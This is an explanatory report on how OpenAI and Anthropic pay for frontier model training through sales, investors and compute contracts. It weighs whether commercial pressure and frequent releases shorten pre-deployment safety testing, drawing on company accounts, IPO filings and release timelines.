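# Selling AI models to pay for training: revenue, release schedules and time for safety testing

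## Why AI companies sell their models

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Building one takes a vast amount of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund this, so they pay for it with revenue from their current models and with money from investors and lenders who are betting that revenue will grow. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), described this as a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in more customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute.

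Friar's account leaves out safety testing. Before a company releases a frontier model, it tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, and the new model earns nothing from customers during the tests. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether commercial pressure has shortened this testing. The answer depends partly on facts about money and dates that companies have been slow to disclose. Anthropic, for example, did not make its accounts public until October 2026, when it filed to sell shares.

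### One model from training to sale

ChatGPT makes a convenient example, because OpenAI described most of the steps when it launched the chatbot.

Training builds a model by feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the text better. ChatGPT began as a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022). After this stage, a model continues whatever text it gets, which makes it a poor assistant, so OpenAI trained it further. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. It repeated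 this process several times.

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Testers sometimes get an early checkpoint, so their findings may not hold for the version that customers receive.

The next step is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before customers can use it. Testers might check whether the model could help a novice break into a computer network, or whether a user can persuade it to answer a request it has refused. OpenAI reported no results of that kind in its ChatGPT post. It wrote that human feedback had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers, and listed known faults, including plausible-sounding falsehoods and occasional compliance with harmful requests. It also used a filter for some kinds of unsafe content, expected the filter to make mistakes, and asked users to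 report problems. Companies now usually publish their test results in a document called a system card. Outside organisations, such as the research non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, run their own tests on some models.

Outsiders can easily misjudge the testing window, which is the time testers have with a model before release. Most of a year passed between the end of GPT-3.5's training and the launch of ChatGPT. But the chatbot did not exist for the first part of that period, and OpenAI's post does not give the date the final version was finished or the length of any test of it. A long gap between training and release is therefore weak evidence of long testing.

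OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" to gather feedback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it an "early demo of what's possible". From that day OpenAI also had to pay for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. Training costs a lot before a model has any customers, but inference costs grow with every question they ask, and a free product brings in no money to cover them. OpenAI later added subscriptions. According to Friar, the company now trains its frontier models on premium hardware and moves high-volume customer work to cheaper machines where it can.

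A company can restrict a release by giving the model only to selected customers or by withholding some of its capabilities. It can also deploy the model internally, for its own staff to use, often well before the public sees it. Internal deployment matters for safety too, since a model can do damage even if it is never sold.

### How research laboratories became sellers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. Its largest early donor, Elon Musk, reduced his commitment in early 2018. OpenAI also had to pay market rates for server time. Its rivals worked inside corporations with huge cloud businesses and, as Fortune (2019) pointed out, did not have to pay those rates.

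On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and explained that it would need to invest "billions of dollars" in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It called the structure "capped-profit". First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the original non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only board members without a financial stake could vote. (OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured again in 2025.)

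None of this yet involved selling anything. OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time and wrote that it could build the most value by working on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to produce a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. In the same announcement, it repeated a promise to merge with a like-minded organisation if that would avoid a competitive race, because such a race "would make it hard to prioritize safety". OpenAI's founders themselves thus put the worry that competition crowds out safety in writing on the day they opened the company to investors.

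Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In its explanation of the deal, quoted by TechTalks, OpenAI said that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that building one "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. But in October Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019), who reported the remark, noted for comparison that the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion a year.

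OpenAI changed its focus on June 11, 2020, fifteen months after the "not commercial products" announcement, when it began to sell access to its GPT-3 models through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. In a list of questions and answers about the release, OpenAI (2020) said that commercial products were one way to secure enough funding to succeed. It then gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the models for anyone to download. The first was that commercial sales help "pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". The second was that such large models are expensive to run, so small firms can use them only if someone else runs them. The third was safety, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off people who misuse it and can widen access gradually.

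OpenAI acted on the third reason at once. It opened the API as a private beta, and its staff reviewed each customer's application before the application could go live. The first reason is harder to assess because OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money between research, safety and policy. A company can truthfully say that sales fund safety work even if it spends nearly all the proceeds on something else.

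In September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and described its API as its "first commercial product" (OpenAI, 2020). ChatGPT then expanded the business from software developers to the general public. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, also began selling its models, though it held back its first Claude model for a time. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

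On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo in preparation for selling shares to the public, which the company expects to do in 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported that the company's guiding measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts future income for less the later it arrives. Brockman wrote that revenue "helps pay for the research and compute" behind cheaper and more widely available capabilities, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the mission, and promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do".

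According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Brockman called two years an extremely long time in AI in the memo and wanted most projects to plan over a shorter period, such as six months. The same account reports that he expected a general reasoning model at the frontier to be the most important basis of revenue over the next two years. The six-month period applied to company projects in general, so the memo doesn't prove that models had a six-month timetable.

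### What they sell today

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for what they use, measured in tokens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines tokens as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Anthropic calls this way of charging its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to supply the substantial majority of revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers can buy from Anthropic directly or through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Individuals can buy a monthly subscription instead. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists the main products as a chatbot, a coding agent and an office-work agent called Cowork.

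Coding agents, which write software, run it and correct their own mistakes with little supervision, have changed the market. An agent calls the underlying model many times for a single job, so one programmer with an agent can use far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot questions. The Wall Street Journal partly credited Claude's coding tool for Anthropic's sales overtaking OpenAI's in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

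OpenAI has the larger consumer business. PYMNTS reported that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also earned money by showing advertisements to the rest, which Altman had earlier called a last resort. Even so, Brockman says business customers now provide most of the company's revenue. Both details come from a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

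Google and Meta, by contrast, can fund models that earn little because both built enormous advertising businesses long before they had frontier models to sell. Even so, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion from investors in the week of Anthropic's filing, Hindustan Times reported. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, rents computing power to it and resells Claude.

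This difference can help explain why testing takes as long as it does. A company that needs revenue from its models to buy compute has a much stronger reason to hurry than Google does. If Google still tests as briefly as OpenAI, the more likely explanation is rivalry between developers, which would persist even if none of them depended on sales.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that selling AI models shortens and worsens safety testing rests on five premises, and some may be false even if others are true. For example, a company may be under strong commercial pressure and still hold a model back, and testing may take less time without becoming less thorough.

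1. *Revenue from current models pays for the compute behind the next ones.* Company accounts can settle much of this, since they record what a company earns, what it spends on compute and who covers the difference. If investors and lenders cover most of the cost, the premise is false as it stands. A weaker version might survive, in which sales matter mainly because they persuade investors to put in more.

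2. *Revenue depends on frequent releases.* Evidence for this would be customers who move their spending to a new model within weeks, or sales that sag when a company has nothing new to offer. An old model that goes on selling would count against it, as would growth that came from lower prices or better software around the same model. These causes are hard to pull apart. When OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached a record in 2026, Bloomberg's report, which ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, credited new models, price cuts and agents together.

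3. *Delay is costly.* The best test is a company that did postpone a model, and what then happened to its customers, its revenue and its standing with investors. Contracts matter here too, because a company that must pay for data centres whether or not it uses them goes on paying while a model waits. The premise looks weaker if companies have delayed and lost little, or if their rivals slowed down at the same time.

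4. *When a launch date and testing conflict, testing gives way.* This takes two findings: that testing windows have shrunk, and that commercial deadlines are the reason. A falling count of days cannot establish the second. The company may have automated its tests, or the new model may be a small update to one that it had already examined at length. Messages or testimony from people who asked for more time and lost out to a launch date would be much stronger evidence. Releases that a company postponed or restricted because of worrying test results would point the other way.

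5. *Shorter testing misses more.* Ideally, someone would give similar teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they found. Failing that, one can look at when testers made their discoveries, and whether serious flaws that surfaced after release were of a kind that a few more weeks would have exposed. If testers find nearly everything important in the first few days, a shorter window costs little. The same holds for flaws that appear only once millions of people are using a model, because no realistic extension of testing before release would catch them.

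## How revenue turns into computing power

Friar supported her flywheel argument with three years of OpenAI's figures. She gave compute as the electrical power that data centres draw, in gigawatts, and revenue as a run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Year | Compute | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
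| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The ratio of revenue to compute stayed near $10 billion per gigawatt because both roughly tripled each year. According to Friar, revenue buys compute, as in the flywheel, and OpenAI would also have gained customers and revenue faster with more compute in those years.

Three data points can't separate these explanations, and the figures would look the same if sales had paid for no training at all. If OpenAI had stopped training in 2023 and used every new chip to serve paying customers, it would still have needed about three times the compute to serve three times the business. To tell whether sales paid for training, we would need to know how OpenAI divided its compute between training and serving customers, and who paid for each part, but Friar's article doesn't include this information.

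The timing also complicates the link between revenue and compute. Friar says that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, so it must have ordered much of its 2025 capacity when its revenue run-rate was still somewhere between $2 billion and $6 billion. OpenAI placed those orders expecting 2025 sales that could help pay the bill when it arrived.

OpenAI probably spent more on computing power alone than it earned in revenue. It earned $10 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that a gigawatt costs the industry about $10–15 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Amodei was doing the arithmetic in his head and Friar doesn't say whether her gigawatts are yearly averages or year-end totals.

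A run-rate also overstates the annual revenue of a company that is growing quickly, because it is calculated as though the latest and best month had lasted all year. OpenAI's run-rate passed $20 billion in 2025, but its revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. Reported run-rates can also be unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие* (2026). The higher number may have been a forecast, since The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

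### From a sale to a data centre

Sales can lead to more compute, or to better use of it, in several ways.

The most direct route from revenue to computing power is cash. A customer pays for tokens, the company pays for the inference that produced them, and it can spend what is left on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Anthropic attributed part of this surplus to some customers paying before its own bills came due.

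Sales also attract money from investors and lenders. Amodei told Patel that a company that spent all its compute on training and served no customers couldn't raise money or make compute deals, so it couldn't buy more compute the next year. Investors can provide far more money than sales do. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). The $122 billion was more than nine times its 2025 revenue. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026).

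Some backers are also suppliers. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible debt, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic is also a large customer of Amazon's cloud and chip businesses, so part of Amazon's money can come back to it as sales.

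Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The supplier has to buy chips and build capacity before Anthropic pays for most of it, and may have to borrow to do so. A forecast of Claude's sales can thus support borrowing by companies that don't make AI models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it the capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026).

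Releasing a model also gives its developers feedback. People use it for jobs the developers had not thought of, and their complaints and failed tasks show what to improve in the next model. This feedback does not provide more chips, but it can help a company get more from the chips it has. Free users supply feedback too, so the benefit depends more on releasing the model than on selling it.

Finally, a company can use its models to speed up its own research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Amodei told Patel that the share of code written by AI is "a very weak criterion" for productivity, because engineers do many things besides writing code. A company can get whatever speedup there is by using a model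 internally before releasing it, so of all these routes, this one gives it the least reason to hurry a public release.

### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

How can an AI company keep losing money if selling its models is good business? Amodei's answer is that the losses come from the next model. He used invented round numbers in his interview with Patel. A company spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it makes

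$$4 - 1 - 1 = 2 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

In that same year, however, the company spends $10 billion training a successor. Its accounts for the year contain the old model's revenue and running costs together with the new model's training:

$$4 - 1 - 10 = -7 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

In this example, the old model earned twice what it cost, but its sales cover only $3 billion of the $10 billion needed to train its successor, so the company has to raise the other $7 billion from outside. If the successor did as well in proportion, it would bring in $40 billion and cost $10 billion to run. The company would then make a $20 billion profit if it spent another $10 billion on training, or a $70 billion loss if it spent $100 billion. The losses would continue for as long as training budgets kept growing tenfold with each model.

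Patel objected that training the next model isn't optional. He said a company that stopped training would be profitable for perhaps two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. Amodei agreed that training the next model is a big part of the business, but said that spending on training can't grow faster than the economy forever and that profits will appear once it levels off. He also expects only three or four companies to survive at the frontier, because entering the market costs so much, and thinks so few competitors won't drive margins to zero.

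Patel's objection seems right for today's companies. If a model earns money only while its maker is training a better one, then the successor's cost is part of the cost of staying in business, and calling the old model profitable leaves it out. Amodei's version still helps explain why investors accept the losses. They are paying for growth, and can hope that the company would earn a profit if its training budget stopped growing.

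Sales help pay for next year's training, but they can also take compute away from training this year. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a company chooses its total compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Amodei gives the example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for customers. That half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. If fewer customers come than planned, the company has spare compute for research but may lose money. If more come, it makes more profit but research "gets squeezed".

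Ordering too much compute is more dangerous than ordering too little. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei described a case in which Anthropic trusted this forecast and committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, or the growth came a year late, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore orders less compute than it would need if its growth continued at that pace, and accepts that it may have to turn some business away.

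Anthropic's revenue run-rate reached $81 billion on October 31, 2026, not far from the path that Amodei had been unwilling to bet on, and the company ran short of compute. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic gave this as the main reason that its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Ordering too little compute therefore led to a quarterly loss, which is much easier to survive than the mistake Amodei feared.

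### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, reported them from audited documents, and the Financial Times confirmed the figures independently. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, as follows:

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Amount | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | 56% |
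| Cost of revenue (mostly running models for users) | $7.5 billion | 22% |
| Marketing and sales | $5.73 billion | 17% |
| Administration | $1.57 billion | 5% |

Running and marketing its models cost OpenAI $13.23 billion, slightly more than its revenue. If customers' payments went to those costs first, investors paid for all of the research.

OpenAI's accounts don't separate training from other research, but its payments to Microsoft suggest how much training cost. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services in 2025. It booked $10.59 billion of this, more than three-fifths, as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the research and development portion was most likely the cost of training.

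Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, which makes it harder to tell who paid for OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $39 billion, but much of it was an accounting charge. Investors held rights that they could convert into a stake, and as OpenAI became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record those rights as a growing debt. The Financial Times put the loss at $8 billion without this charge and other non-cash items. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026) lists computing credits from Microsoft among the items left out. OpenAI spends no cash on the compute it gets with these credits, but an investor is still providing it. The $8 billion figure is therefore a fair guide to how fast OpenAI was using up its cash, but it understates how much of its compute investors paid for.

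OpenAI's revenue and losses both grew in 2026. In the first quarter, it had $5.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). Its cash fell by only $3.7 billion, partly because it paid staff $2.3 billion in shares. In the third quarter, revenue was about $10 billion and the operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS. In December, CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027. The report also gave a revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027, three times the 2026 level. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so OpenAI would be getting more money from investors than from customers that year.

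### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is also mostly an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes convertible into shares, and the notes rose in value along with the company. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

Revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion, and compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier compute had cost about twice what Anthropic earned. The filing lets readers go further and estimate what the compute was for, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) did:

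| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and about 19 cents on partner fees and marketing. That left 66 cents, or roughly $10.7 billion in all, which was enough to pay for all its research compute and still leave nearly $5 billion for salaries and other costs. OpenAI had nothing left at the same point in its 2025 accounts.

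A year earlier the two companies looked much more alike. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 2 cents of each dollar after the same deductions, so its sales were paying for almost no training either. The gap seems to have opened in about a year, as Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold and its compute costs rose not quite fourfold. Part of this change could reverse. Tom's Hardware points out that a compute shortage had limited how much Anthropic could spend on serving, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

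These figures allow a rough check on Amodei's claim that each model pays for itself. The $10.7 billion Anthropic had left in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $7.3 billion it spent on compute for all purposes in 2025, so the models on sale had probably earned back the cost of the compute that went into them. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, but its 2025 revenue exceeded the cost of running its models by only $5.57 billion, before marketing costs. This comparison is a little harsh on OpenAI, because research and development includes salaries and projects it never sold, and some models keep earning for longer than a year. Still, Amodei's claim fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI.

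Anthropic did lose money in its early years, however, and investors covered the losses. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to passages of the filing quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. So it had used up only about $9.4 billion more than it had earned since it was founded. Why does it need such a large reserve if its customers can pay for today's training?

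### Counting what Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic needs the reserve because it has promised to spend far more than it earns. Reported totals range from $450 billion to $900 billion, mostly because people counted at different times and included different contracts.

A draft of the prospectus included about $450 billion of cloud agreements running over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. This count appears to leave out the roughly $161 billion that Anthropic owes Broadcom, since the Broadcom deals are equipment leases. Together the two amounts come to about $611 billion, which fits the total of over $600 billion that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) attributes to the same draft, along with talks about $150 billion more. The article also gives a total of $518 billion for a September draft, but that number deserves some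 caution because the article is a repost on a partisan site.

Anthropic left the total blank in the filing it published on October 26, and reporters added up the contracts themselves. Tom's Hardware arrived at $782–807 billion. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the New York Times also got a total of up to $807 billion. Both totals combine required and possible payments. For example, they include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, though either side can cancel that contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

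Anthropic disclosed the missing figure on November 2. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, not counting another $150–175 billion in likely payments that Anthropic excluded because those deals have no fixed price. By the time of the listing, the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

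| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Long-term compute commitments |
| About $450 billion | October draft | Cloud agreements, apparently without equipment leases |
| Over $600 billion | October draft | Cloud agreements and other infrastructure |
| $782–807 billion | October 26 filing | Reporters' sums of the named contracts, with maximums and estimates |
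| $895.4 billion | November 2 filing | Anthropic's own total, without deals that have no fixed price |
| $900.9 billion | November listing | The same total, updated |

The Tribune reported that about $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due before December 2030. That amount is close to the $450 billion of cloud agreements only by coincidence, since the $450 billion is the total for certain contracts over their full terms.

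The pressure on Anthropic from its computing contracts depends more on their terms than on their total. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. The data-centre company Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered. The SpaceXAI deal costs about $3.1 billion a month at full size, but Anthropic can end it fairly soon.

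Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave than Anthropic is. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, NDTV Profit reported, and many customers have no long-term contract. Muppidi and Hirsch note that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Usage-based sales also made up most of the growth over those nine months, rising by $24.2 billion while subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

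Anthropic looks able to afford its spending commitments in the near term. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, when it had a revenue run-rate of about $71 billion and $132 billion in the bank. Later years will be harder, though, as Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. It also notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, and that nobody yet knows whether this was a pause or a sign that demand was nearing its limit.

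### What the listing added

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold 956.4 million new shares for about $79.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Its founders sold another 23.6 million shares and kept the roughly $2 billion from them. Separately, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price. After fees, Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from its sales to the public and to these companies.

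It plans to spend the money on compute and infrastructure, staff and general running costs, but has not said how much will go to each. Even if all of it went to compute, it would cover less than 12% of the $900.9 billion. The money would, however, pay the bills for about eighteen months at the coming year's rate, even without revenue from customers.

Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took the rest. All seven sell chips or cloud services, and several have contracts with Anthropic. Investors worry about such circular financing because a supplier that funds its own customer can make demand look stronger than it is. The amounts here seem too small to inflate demand much. Google's $10 billion is about 8% of what Anthropic has committed to pay Google. Some of the money was also not new, because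 Google's purchase reduced what it still owed Anthropic under an earlier agreement and AMD's counted towards an earlier promise.

### Who pays for training

Money is interchangeable, so accounts can't show whether a particular customer or investor paid for a particular training run. The table instead compares the share of each company's total operating costs that its revenue would cover, calculated from the accounts and reports above. OpenAI's 2026 figure is rougher than the rest because it relies on reported quarterly results.

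| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, January–September 2026 | about $22 billion | $30.3 billion | about 42% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $5.2 billion | about 33% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 96% |

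Investors pay for most or all of OpenAI's training, while revenue from customers roughly covers the cost of serving them and finding new ones. The first premise, that sales pay for training directly, is therefore false for OpenAI at least through 2025, and probably for 2026 as well. The weaker claim that sales help raise money for training is better supported, because OpenAI's sales have persuaded investors to provide sums that the sales themselves could never have produced. The company will need those investors again if it uses up another $40 billion in 2027.

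In 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers began to cover the cost of its current training. Investors' money backs its contracts for computing power in later years, which Anthropic signed on the assumption that sales would grow to several times today's level. If they don't, it will have to pay for much of that computing power from its reserves or with new money from investors.

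## Why companies release often and what a delay costs

Anthropic's compute contracts depend on sales growth. In the September 2026 draft of its prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, the company wrote that new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue. It also wrote that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express.

Companies have a legal reason to list in a prospectus everything that might hurt their business, so Anthropic may have overstated how much depends on each release. The passage is better evidence of what its managers believe, and they have acted accordingly. On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Reuters described the release as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Dagens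 PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic said the call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to the ones it was selling.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a list of models and their release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week of August 2025. The table shows the main models that followed, leaving out smaller versions and premium ones.

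| OpenAI | Days since previous | Anthropic | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 13, 2025) | 98 | Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 11) | 28 | Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5, 2026) | 56 | Opus 4.7 (April 16) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 5) | 28 | Opus 4.8 (May 28) | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 23) | 49 | Fable 5 (June 9) | 12 |

A new model is not always more capable than the last one. GPT-5.1, for example, scored no higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, into a single score.

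In July 2026, Epoch used the index to calculate how long each top model had led. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

These figures exaggerate how quickly one company overtakes another, because Epoch counts a change of leader even when both models come from the same company. For example, o1 took the lead from another OpenAI model, o1-mini, and together they kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty range for each score spanned more than 11 points. Slightly different test results would have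 produced an eighteenth change.

A company can therefore lead the index for much longer than seven weeks. But OpenAI had to keep releasing models while it led, and it stayed ahead partly by replacing its own best one.

### Do new models bring in new money?

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This shows that customers move to new models quickly, but not that revenue depends on frequent releases. A company that replaces its models every two or three months would get a similar figure even if its customers would have spent just as much on the old ones.

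Falling prices are a better reason to think that an old model would earn less. The price of AI text processing fell 97% from the end of 2024 to the autumn of 2026, according to data from Morningstar, an investment research firm. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Epoch estimates that models anyone can download for free are only about four months behind the best paid models. A company that stopped releasing new models would soon compete with free ones of similar quality, and would probably have to cut its prices to keep its customers.

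Some customers will pay extra for the best model. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that downloadable models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money developers spent there.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is an imperfect test of what happens when a company's new models disappoint customers. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz blames this partly on quality, since users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Other causes were a shortage of compute, possibly a summer dip in demand, and a US government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for some weeks after their June launch. But the slowdown came just after Anthropic had been releasing main models faster than before, so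 frequent releases alone did not keep growth up. The disappointing models did not do severe damage either, since 45% growth in three months would be excellent for almost any other company.

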